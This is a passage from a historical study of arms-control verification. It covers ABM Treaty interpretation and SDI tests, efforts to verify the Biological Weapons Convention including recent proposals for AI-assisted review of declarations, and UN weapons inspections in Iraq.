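Later statements by both governments are stronger evidence for the narrow interpretation. In 1976 Karpov told the Americans that the word "currently" suited the ABM Treaty because it had no expiry date, which makes sense only if the definition was meant to cover later inventions. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's broadcast, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in *Pravda* that Article V banned testing laser and beam weapons in space. The US defence secretary had given the Senate the narrow interpretation in 1972, in a written answer about lasers, and Senator James Buckley opposed the treaty because it would stop work on lasers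 in space. Sofaer first claimed that the Senate record supported him, then withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States signed but never ratified, a treaty's text and the parties' later practice outrank the negotiating record, the source Sofaer relied on most. All three support the narrow interpretation much better than the broad one. Supporters of the broad interpretation did have a fair complaint about the drafting. The American delegation had orders not to discuss future systems in detail, and it had to settle for an adverb in the text and conversations that were never recorded in a signed document.

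### Congress as the enforcer

Early in 1987 press reports suggested that the administration would soon start testing under the broad interpretation. Nunn warned Reagan of "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions", because the Senate had approved the treaty under the narrow interpretation. Sofaer's new 300-page study, which Reagan sent to Congress that May, again supported the broad interpretation. Reagan threatened to veto any bill that let Congress block tests, but late that year Congress barred spending on SDI tests that went beyond the narrow interpretation, and it renewed the restriction in the following years.

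Congress could enforce a limit on development in a way that Soviet intelligence could not, because it saw budgets and test plans before any flight test and could stop an experiment by refusing to fund it. The Soviet Union had no comparable body to restrain its own weapons designers.

### Experiments designed around definitions

Under the narrow interpretation, people could still argue about what a "component" was and what counted as a test "in an ABM mode". SDI's managers designed experiments to fit within that interpretation.

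In September 1986 the Delta 180 experiment put two satellites into orbit. One rammed the other, which was firing its engine to imitate a rising missile. The attacking satellite reached about 3 km per second, but a useful weapon would have needed 5 to 10. The target broadcast its position and carried a large radar reflector, which made it thousands of times easier to find. Because the attacker could not have caught a real missile, the Pentagon could argue that it was not a component of an ABM system. The experiment still showed that a homing device could hit an accelerating object in space.

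The Pentagon wanted to go further in the next experiment, Delta 181, by intercepting a target launched from Earth. In *Broad Interpretation*, a March 1987 memorandum to Shultz, Nitze explained why even the broad interpretation might not allow this. A rocket that destroys missiles is an "interceptor", one of the three components named in Article II, so neither country could test it in space. Pentagon lawyers replied that infrared homing made it a new kind of device. But the United States had studied such rockets in the early 1960s and had an infrared-guided interceptor programme in 1972. Even if the rocket did not count as an ABM interceptor, Article VI banned testing it against strategic missiles. Nitze thought the United States could not let the Soviet Union exempt its Moscow interceptors from the treaty by changing their guidance. Delta 181 flew in February 1988 without an interception.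 Its sensors only observed 14 objects, including mock warheads and decoys, which raised no serious legal question.

Other projects' compliance with the treaty was more doubtful. The Airborne Optical Adjunct was a Boeing 767 with an infrared telescope for tracking warheads. Its name implied that it was legal, since the treaty allowed "adjuncts" but banned airborne components that could replace a radar. SDI officials first wrote that it would find targets and pass them to a ground radar, and later that it could not do a radar's basic job. For Zenith Star, a planned laser in orbit, a 1988 Pentagon memorandum argued that firing at rockets would not be a test in an ABM mode, partly because the rockets would be accelerating downwards. It also cited the laser's slow turning and its battery life of only half an hour. A Soviet analyst could have observed the rockets' direction, but not the state of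 the batteries.

Brent Scowcroft, who became President Bush's national security adviser in 1989, had suggested a simpler rule, which was to ask whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union conduct the same test. The United States would surely have objected to a Soviet test like Zenith Star.

### Deadlock at Reykjavik

The Soviet government wanted to stop SDI at an earlier stage than the treaty required. In January 1985 Gromyko told Senator Gary Hart that research was "ninety percent" of developing a weapon, so a moratorium on testing would not be enough. By October a Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, had retreated to the principle that "what cannot be observed does not exist". The Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987) describes these changes in the Soviet position and prints the draft that Gorbachev took to his summit with Reagan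 in Reykjavik in October 1986.

Reagan and Gorbachev discussed making deep cuts in nuclear weapons and even eliminating them. Gorbachev's condition was that for ten years neither side would test "space-based elements" of a missile defence in outer space, "except research and testing in laboratories". Shultz said SDI could not proceed "at all forcefully" under this condition, and the summit ended without an agreement.

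The narrow interpretation already banned testing space weapons, but it allowed experiments with devices too weak to count as components. Gorbachev's draft would have changed the treaty to ban these experiments too, including Delta 180, which the United States had flown only a month earlier. The Los Angeles Times went too far in inferring that Gorbachev, by asking for this change, had conceded that the treaty did not stop SDI.

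The word "laboratory" also caused confusion. The Americans left Iceland thinking that Gorbachev wanted to ban all work outside laboratories, but Soviet officials then denied it. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the phrase about space was unclear too, and might have banned every test above the atmosphere or only tests of objects that completed an orbit. A rocket can carry a sensor into space for several minutes before it falls back, and engineers can learn much the same from that flight as from an orbital test.

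At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev combined the two positions in one sentence. They would observe the treaty "as signed in 1972" while conducting "testing as required", and each government claimed that this supported its view. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to sign START without settling the question, but warned that it might withdraw from START if the United States broke the narrow limits.

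### The Krasnoyarsk radar

While lawyers argued over SDI, the Soviet Union was breaking a much clearer rule. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, but the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was about 740 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and space-tracking radars were legal anywhere. Satellite images could show a radar's size, position and direction, but not its purpose. This one looked like eight other Soviet early-warning radars, and its antennas stood at an angle suited to detecting missiles coming over the horizon. It also filled a large gap in Soviet coverage, and there was no convincing reason to put a space-tracking radar there.

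The broad interpretation made it harder to press the charge that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty. Agreed Statement F exempted radars for tracking objects in space, without restricting their location. As Nitze warned in 1985, the Americans had to read that exemption in light of the whole treaty to make their case, yet they were taking the opposite approach to Agreed Statement D. The Soviet Union also complained about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, far from the edge of American territory. The United States said that it was only modernising old sites, but its legal case was not strong.

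In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group from the US Congress visit the Krasnoyarsk radar. The visitors found an empty shell with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blasts, which suggested that it was meant for early warning rather than for controlling a missile defence. Gorbachev stopped construction the next month. In 1989 his government agreed to dismantle the radar, and that October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. Satellites had provided strong evidence of the violation within months of the radar's discovery, but the Soviet Union admitted it only after six years and a change of leadership.

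### Replacing words with numbers

The treaty already set one numerical limit, three million watt-square metres for certain radars. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists proposed similar limits for newer technologies. It argued that governments could establish whether a mirror was more than two metres across even if they never agreed on what a "component" was.

For lasers, other American analysts proposed limiting brightness, which determines how quickly a beam can destroy a target at a given distance. For an ideal beam,

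B = PA/λ²

where P is the power in watts, A is the area of the mirror in square metres and λ is the wavelength in metres. Zenith Star was to combine a two-megawatt laser with a four-metre mirror, which has an area of about 12.6 square metres. At a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a metre, its brightness would have been about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts per steradian, a unit of solid angle. One proposed ceiling was 10¹⁷, so Zenith Star would have exceeded it roughly thirtyfold. A two-metre mirror would have cut the brightness to a quarter, but engineers could have made up for this by quadrupling the power.

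Each proposed number had a weakness of this kind.

| Device | Proposed limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laser in space | Brightness of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts per steradian | Operators can lower the power during a test |
| Large mirror in space | Diameter of two metres, or up to three | The Hubble Space Telescope's mirror measures 2.4 metres |
| Homing rocket in space | Speed of 1 to 2 km per second | Engineers can test the homing device and a faster rocket separately |
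| Defence against shorter-range missiles | No tests against targets with ranges above 500 km | One Soviet system had already flown against faster targets |

Thresholds were still useful despite these problems. A laser able to destroy missiles protected against it would need a brightness of about 10²², a hundred thousand times the higher ceiling, so an observer could be wrong by a factor of ten without missing a serious weapon. Gorbachev suggested in April 1987 that experts draw up a list of devices to keep out of space, and Nitze also wanted to explore definitions. But American negotiators in Geneva had instructions to repeat the broad interpretation and not to discuss compromises, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

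### The demarcation agreements

The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993. By then the United States was more worried about shorter-range missiles, such as those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The ABM Treaty allowed defences against them but did not specify how fast or how far a missile had to fly to count as strategic.

In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements to distinguish defenses against shorter-range missiles from the ABM systems the treaty limited. Interceptors with speeds of up to 3 km per second would comply if their test targets did not exceed 5 km per second or a range of 3,500 km. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but each government would decide for itself whether such a system complied. The parties also banned space-based interceptors for use against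 shorter-range missiles, including space-based substitutes that relied on other physical principles.

The limits on a target's speed and range are consistent with each other. A missile on the most efficient path to a point 3,500 km away reaches about 5.2 km per second, while one with a range of 10,000 km reaches about 7.2 km per second. Foreign radars can measure the speed, and the launch and landing points give the range. But the numerical limits did not cover the quality of the sensors guiding an interceptor, which could matter as much as its speed. For the fast interceptors that caused the most concern, the agreement relied on each government's own judgement.

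Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed both them and the ABM Treaty itself. In 2000 the Russian parliament made their ratification a condition for bringing the START II treaty into force, so neither START II nor the agreements took effect.

### The American withdrawal

Critics also doubted that the treaty had been worth keeping. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reported in *Clinton's ABM Treaty Muddle* that the Soviet Union increased its deliverable strategic warheads from just over 2,000 in 1972 to more than 12,000 by 1990. Limits on defences therefore did not stop offensive forces from growing, but it is unclear from these figures how many warheads the Soviet Union would have built to overcome a nationwide American defence.

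President George W. Bush had a more immediate objection, that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against smaller hostile states. The treaty was restricting tests. In October 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that the Pentagon had postponed plans to track a long-range missile target with a ship's radar because this might violate the treaty. On 13 December Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake, and the day after the withdrawal it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That October an American destroyer's radar tracked the target in a missile defence test.

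## 1991–2026: attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

In July 2001, the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that diplomats had been negotiating since 1995. The protocol would have added declarations, visits and investigations, which the Convention had lacked since 1972. British, American and Russian experts had already tried inspecting one another's biological sites, with poor results.

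### The first visits to Biopreparat

In 1990, after Vladimir Pasechnik's defection, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat, the civilian side of the Soviet weapons programme. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Diplomats first had to agree on the sites, the length of the visits, and the team's size and vaccinations. According to Kelly, these long negotiations gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

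The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of fine particles or droplets). They also argued over access to a chamber built for explosive tests. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

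A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. It saw old fermenters, storage bunkers and weapons-filling lines from the programme Nixon had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly dismisses this claim as an attempt to match Western concerns about the Soviet programme. But the Soviet visitors, like the Western ones, could not tell from the equipment what its owners intended.

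### Why the trilateral visits stalled

In September 1992 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended offensive research, and it agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors had to give 24 hours' notice and explain their concerns. Further rules agreed in May 1993 introduced managed access, which lets inspectors in while allowing the host to protect its secrets.

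British and American teams visited four Russian sites, the most they were allowed, in October 1993 and January 1994. Two of the sites, the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russian officials defined a site by its legal status, so the visitors could enter those organisations' buildings only if they gave up a visit elsewhere.

Even so, at three of the sites the inspectors saw production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines and stricter containment than the current work needed. Such large fixtures are difficult to remove before a visit and hard to explain as part of vaccine production. Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Soviet violations after 1975 but produced no "smoking gun". He credits much of the visits' success to the defectors. Ken Alibek, who took part in the 1991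 visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

Russian teams visited three American sites and one British site in early 1994. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. One of these, at Vigo in Indiana, had been equipped to grow anthrax in the Second World War, and what remained clearly dated from the 1940s. The British site belonged to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which the Russians suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and it handled the visit comfortably with help from government advisers.

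The process then stalled because Russia would not open its military sites. In October 1994 Russia gave a presentation on its past weapons work that fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The three sides also argued about visits to facilities in other countries, and ministers had more promising business with Russia to attend to. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply.

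Kelly thought managed access had failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation. Inspectors will suspect both a company that covers a machine to protect a trade secret and an institute that covers the same machine to hide a weapon.

### The 21 measures of VEREX

In September 1991 the Convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and examined 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, collecting trade data and photographing sites from satellites. Others had to be done on site, including interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations of staff and permanent monitoring by instruments or inspectors.

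For each measure, the experts considered what it could reveal, whether it could distinguish permitted work from prohibited work, what it would cost and how much it would put confidential information at risk. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some measures could be more useful in combination than separately.

At a vaccine plant, for example, a satellite can photograph the building but not what is growing inside. The owner can declare what the building is for, but the declaration may be false. Samples might reveal an undeclared microbe, unless the staff have sterilised the equipment, and finding anthrax proves little in a plant that makes anthrax vaccine. An auditor can compare the nutrients the plant bought with the vaccine it sold. A violator could defeat any one of these checks fairly easily, but would find it much harder to keep the building, the declaration,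 the samples and the accounts consistent with one another.

VEREX did not say whether any combination of measures would be good enough for a treaty. That was a political question, and in 1994 the Convention's members gave it to the new Ad Hoc Group, with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding agreement.

### The draft protocol

The Ad Hoc Group, also chaired by Tóth, began work in 1995. Its draft filled up with rival wordings in square brackets. In spring 2001 Tóth issued a compromise, the Composite Text, which proposed an international organisation with four main tools.

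| Tool | When it applied | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Every year | To list defence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous microbes |
| Random visits | At declared sites, with about two weeks' notice | To check that declarations were accurate |
| Clarification visits | When consultations had not settled a question about a declaration | To resolve that question |
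| Challenge investigations | At a member's request, subject to a vote by an executive council | To examine a suspected site, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak |

The random visits were deliberately mild. The visitors were not looking for a violation, and the host largely decided what they could see. A challenge investigation was more intrusive, but the host could still use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the Convention, as long as it tried to address the inspectors' concerns another way.

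Inspectors under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention already worked in a similar way. Their analytical instruments could run "blinded" software, which reports only whether a chemical relevant to the treaty is present (Mathews 2002, *The OPCW at five*). This method is harder to apply to biology because a company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe it has spent years improving, and anyone who leaves with a few living cells can grow more.

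Several governments held practice inspections during the 1990s. Britain ran them at pharmaceutical sites, Canada and the Netherlands held one together at a large vaccine plant, and Britain and Brazil conducted a joint practice visit. The teams generally reported that experienced inspectors could judge whether a site's equipment, staff and records matched its stated purpose, and that hosts could protect commercial secrets. Touring the site, talking to staff and reading documents were often more useful than taking samples.

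These trials were good evidence that inspections need not ruin an honest company. But because the hosts had volunteered, the trials, like SIPRI's earlier one, were only weak evidence that inspectors could catch a company that was cheating. The visits to Russia were a more realistic test, and the inspectors there had needed defectors to tell them where to look.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft, even with further changes. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other governments knew the Americans were critical, but that few expected them to reject the whole form of negotiation as well as the document.

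The American government's main technical argument was that the protocol would not catch violators. A state with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it out of its declaration, so no random visit would reach it. If the state hid the work inside a declared vaccine plant, it would have two weeks to clean up and a peaceful explanation for whatever remained.

Defenders of the protocol replied that it was meant to deter violations and make them harder and riskier, and that nobody had promised it would catch every one. A defector or a satellite might expose a hidden site, and the state's failure to declare it would itself be suspicious. The protocol's challenge investigations could also cover undeclared sites. Under the existing Convention, states could only consult one another or complain to the Security Council, where Russia and China, among others, had a veto.

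Both sides had a point, because random visits might worry a government that valued its reputation but would not stop a determined one. Suppose, as an invented example, that members declare 1,200 sites and the organisation visits 100 of them at random each year. A violator at a declared site would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one visit within ten years. If each visit had a one-in-five chance of exposing the violation, the chance of being caught in that time would be about 15 per cent. A violator at an undeclared site would face no random visits at all.

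The second American objection concerned trade secrets. Mahley said the protocol "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The American pharmaceutical industry had campaigned against intrusive visits, and Kelly believes that the 1994 visits to Pfizer contributed to the rejection. He thinks the visits probably didn't compromise Pfizer's commercial interests, but they alarmed the whole industry. Defenders of the protocol pointed to the trial inspections, the chemical industry's acceptance of inspectors and the host's control over random visits.

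The third objection was about biodefence. The United States had by far the largest programme for protecting people against biological attack, so it would have had the most to declare. Its officials feared that declarations and visits would show an enemy which agents American vaccines and detectors could not handle. Supporters of these measures answered that a declaration could describe a programme without listing its weaknesses, and that secrecy about such work made other governments suspicious.

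American officials called the protocol too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for honest states. These complaints are compatible, though the officials were sometimes accused of contradicting themselves. If the hosts of an inspection may conceal enough to protect a valuable strain, they can also hide a weapon. But this is an argument against almost any inspection of dual-use laboratories, and the Bush administration offered no other way to verify the Convention.

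The United States was one obstacle among several. China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan had resisted moving from the bracketed draft to Tóth's compromise, according to Rissanen's *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002). After the American rejection, they were among the states most eager to resume talks, which by then carried no risk for them. The Ad Hoc Group broke up in the early hours of 18 August, too divided even to agree on a report.

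### Three American defence projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In one, the government had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading anthrax. In another, it had built a mock germ factory. In the third, it planned to reproduce a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made and that could allegedly defeat a vaccine.

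Each project had a plausible defensive purpose. Tests of the bomblet could show how far it would spread spores, and the factory could help intelligence agencies learn what signs a small weapons plant gives off. Scientists needed the Russian strain to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. The Defense Department said all the work was consistent with the Convention.

But a weapons programme would also build a bomblet, set up a factory and make anthrax that resists vaccines. Some experts thought the projects broke the Convention. The bomblet was the hardest to defend, because Article I allows microbes for protective purposes but has no such exception for weapons designed to deliver them. The government could reply that a test model was not "designed" for hostile use. That again made legality depend on intention, which outsiders had been unable to determine at Biopreparat.

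Scowcroft's rule for missile defence tests also applies here. American officials would surely have objected if they had discovered a Russian bomblet, germ factory and vaccine-resistant strain that Moscow had never mentioned. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left the three projects out of its annual declarations to the other members. Declaring them would not have settled whether they were legal, but it would have removed one reason for suspicion. Critics now suspected that the United States had rejected the protocol to keep inspectors away from such work. The timing gives that suspicion some support, but the arguments about trade secrets and detection were much older than the newspaper report.

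A month later, letters containing anthrax began to kill people in the United States, five in all. Some diplomats hoped the anthrax attacks would change American policy, but the administration said 11 September had only strengthened its view that the focus should be on the use of biological weapons. President Bush proposed national criminal laws, better disease control, a code of conduct for scientists and investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Unlike the protocol and a European counterproposal, the American plan for investigations did not cover suspicious facilities and would have left the host country in control of the area under investigation.

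At the Convention's review conference that autumn, John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Sudan of running secret biological weapons programmes. Less than two hours before the conference was due to end, his delegation proposed annual meetings on condition that members cancel the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. It instead adjourned for a year in disarray. Members later settled for regular meetings that could discuss the Convention but not negotiate a verification system.

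### Annual declarations

Without a protocol, the main source of official information is a set of annual reports called confidence-building measures. Members agreed on them in 1986, began filing them in 1987 and expanded them in 1991. The reports cover high-containment laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine plants and past weapons work. Governments have made a political commitment to file them, but the Convention does not legally require it, and nobody has the job of checking what governments write.

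Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper, give figures for the Convention's 189 members as of mid-2025:

- 60 had filed every year since 2020.
- 76 had filed in some of those years.
- 53 had filed nothing in that period, including 35 that had never filed at all.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a shortage of staff and the work of collecting information from several ministries, rather than to political resistance. A missing report is therefore poor evidence of a weapons programme, and a report that appears complete does not prove there is none, because a state can leave projects out, as the United States did.

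Many of the reports are also closed to the public. Of the 113 members that filed in 2025, 74 restricted access, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* That left 39 public reports, from about a fifth of the membership. The form on past programmes covers only research and development since 1946, which Kelly considered too little to judge how large a programme had been or whether a state had dismantled it.

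### The working group of 2022

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a result. It missed its December 2025 deadline, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that should have considered its report. One idea in the draft was another working group to develop concrete verification measures, "including possible legally binding measures".

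When the group met again in August 2026, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, announced on the second day that delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). No member is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text, so the high percentage did not mean that the group was close to success. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes progress on a body to review new science but deep disagreement over controls on exports of biological materials and technology.

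The session ended on 21 August with a brief procedural report, and the Convention's support unit circulated another draft six days later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). One week of negotiation remained, in December, before the 2027 review conference.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called this a meaningful change in rhetoric from a country that had long resisted verification. It also noted that Russia had described the idea as "brilliant".

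The government published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a specialist who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session. Instead it held a lunchtime event, at which Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his remarks, without connecting it to AI. When the August 2026 session opened, it had only one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

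Smith and colleagues suggest that governments use language models to extract facts from their own records and compare each declaration with earlier ones. If a laboratory disappeared from one year's form, the software would flag it and an official would find out why. They also suggest storing a "hash" of each declaration, a short code calculated from its contents, in a shared, time-stamped digital ledger. If anyone later altered the declaration, its hash would no longer match the stored one, though a matching hash would not prove that the declaration was true.

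Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial in which AI would search declarations and public sources for discrepancies, such as a sudden drop in publications from an active laboratory. Human analysts would review each lead, and the state concerned could reply in writing before anyone asked for formal consultations. The method would work best on countries that publish a lot, so it might raise more questions about an open democracy than about a closed state with a weapons programme. Two-thirds of declarations are restricted, so a system that used only public ones would also miss most of the official evidence.

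AI could read more documents than the Convention's small support staff can, and the cross-checking that VEREX recommended could take much less work. Leads from AI might partly replace the information that defectors provided in the 1990s. But someone would still have to visit the laboratory, and the Convention gives no one the right to do so. Smith and colleagues point out that the Convention also has no body that could assess an AI system's findings and no agreed procedure for disputing them.

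The working group's final scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention still provided no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

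## 1991–2026: inspectors looking for weapons research in Iraq and Iran

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but had not ratified it when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out early the next year. To obtain a formal ceasefire, Iraq had to accept the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which covered research as well as weapons and sent inspectors to look for both.

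### What Iraq had to give up

Iraq had to let the inspectors destroy or remove its chemical and biological weapons and "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities" for them. It also had to promise not to develop such weapons again. Similar terms applied to nuclear weapons. The rule on missiles was looser. It banned only those with ranges above 150 km, so Iraqi engineers could keep their skills by developing shorter-range ones.

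Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect nuclear sites, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the rest. UNSCOM could also choose sites that Iraq had not declared, a power the UN Security Council confirmed that October. Under further agreements and resolutions, inspectors could arrive without notice, copy documents, question staff and fly their own aircraft. The Council would keep its ban on Iraqi exports until Iraq had disarmed.

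These were the strongest inspection rights since the Allies licensed research in occupied Germany. But Saddam Hussein's government still ran the ministries and laboratories, and it decided to hide much of what it had.

### How the inspectors found hidden work

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors had regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad and reported no violations. Their job was to check the uranium Iraq had declared, but other buildings on the site housed part of a secret enrichment programme. In June 1991, American satellites showed Iraqi crews moving large round objects between military sites. Inspectors caught up with a convoy near Fallujah and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The trucks were carrying magnets for calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes in a magnetic field. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for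 the Hiroshima bomb and had long ago published much of the technology, but few analysts expected anyone to use it again.

The magnets showed that Iraq was enriching uranium, but not that it was designing a bomb. Proof of the design work came from documents. In September 1991 inspectors searched two office buildings in Baghdad and refused to give up the files they found in the second. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in the car park for four days. One document from the search was a progress report on bomb design at Al Atheer, which Iraq had described as a centre for materials research. Inspectors had already visited Al Atheer, but its equipment could have been used for either purpose. The IAEA had the site's main buildings demolished in 1992.

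Biological research was harder to expose. In August 1991 Iraq admitted to some military research, which it first called defensive. It said that a plant at Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, made animal feed. UNSCOM's inspectors interviewed the staff repeatedly and compared their answers. Managers struggled to explain why a feed plant needed so much security and such widely spaced buildings.

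The inspectors then asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq. In 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used at most about 200 kg a year, so this was enough for nearly two centuries. It had arrived in large drums, although hospitals usually buy small packs because the medium spoils after opening. Iraqi officials said they had sent the surplus to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it. By spring 1995 UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied putting them into weapons.

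Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government, afraid of what he might reveal, admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Kamel for hiding the evidence and took inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents. It also disclosed a 1990 plan to make a nuclear bomb quickly from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards.

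An audit of the kind the VEREX experts recommended led Iraq to confess to the central part of its biological programme before Kamel defected, although he often gets the credit for exposing it. His defection revealed the weapons themselves, which inspectors had not found in four years of searching.

### How missing proof became proof of weapons

Kamel also told UN officials that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons in 1991. American officials later cited his defection as evidence of what Iraq could hide, but rarely mentioned this claim, which was largely true. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its undeclared stock in the summer of 1991 to keep inspectors from finding it. It kept few records, so once it admitted to having had the weapons, it could not show that they were gone.

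UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Newspapers then reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, which gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, included in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). They could now enter presidential palaces and interview scientists without Iraqi officials present.

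Much of the argument that winter was about material "unaccounted for". Analysts calculated this by estimating how much of an agent Iraq had produced and subtracting what it had used or verifiably destroyed. In a hypothetical case, a plant made 10,000 litres, give or take 20 per cent, and inspectors can confirm the destruction of 8,000 litres, give or take 10 per cent. The difference is 2,000 litres, but if the two errors are independent, it is uncertain by about 2,150 litres, so there may be nothing left to find.

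Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed its weapons was weak evidence either way, since it would have lacked proof whether it had kept them or destroyed them in secret. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM's successor, warned the Security Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed. President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had once had the means to make over 25,000 litres of anthrax and had given no evidence of destroying it. That estimate came largely from the missing growth medium, a gap in Iraq's accounts that had exposed a real programme in 1995 but now supported the false conclusion that Iraq still had weapons.

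The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no banned chemical or biological stockpile. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, reported on 7 March that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The one clear violation the inspectors caught was the Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown up to 183 km in tests, above the 150 km limit. They had destroyed about 70 of the missiles by the time the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

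After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, could search any laboratory and question captured officials. Its 2004 report found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, with only some old chemical shells remaining. It found no biological weapons programme after 1996. Saddam had hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended, and did not want Iran to know how weak he was.

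The UN inspectors had missed some research. Iraq's intelligence service had run small undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, mostly for assassinations. Mahdi Obeidi had led the work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and had kept a set of drawings and key parts buried in his garden for 12 years. Both discoveries were far smaller than the arsenal that the invading governments had described. By UNIDIR's standard, which counts only violations that matter militarily, the inspections had worked, although Obeidi's drawings could have saved a new programme years of effort.

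### Research declarations under the Additional Protocol

The failure at Tuwaitha persuaded governments that the IAEA had to know about more than declared uranium. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, is a standard text that states can add to their safeguards agreements. In March 2023 it was in force in 141 states, according to the IAEA.

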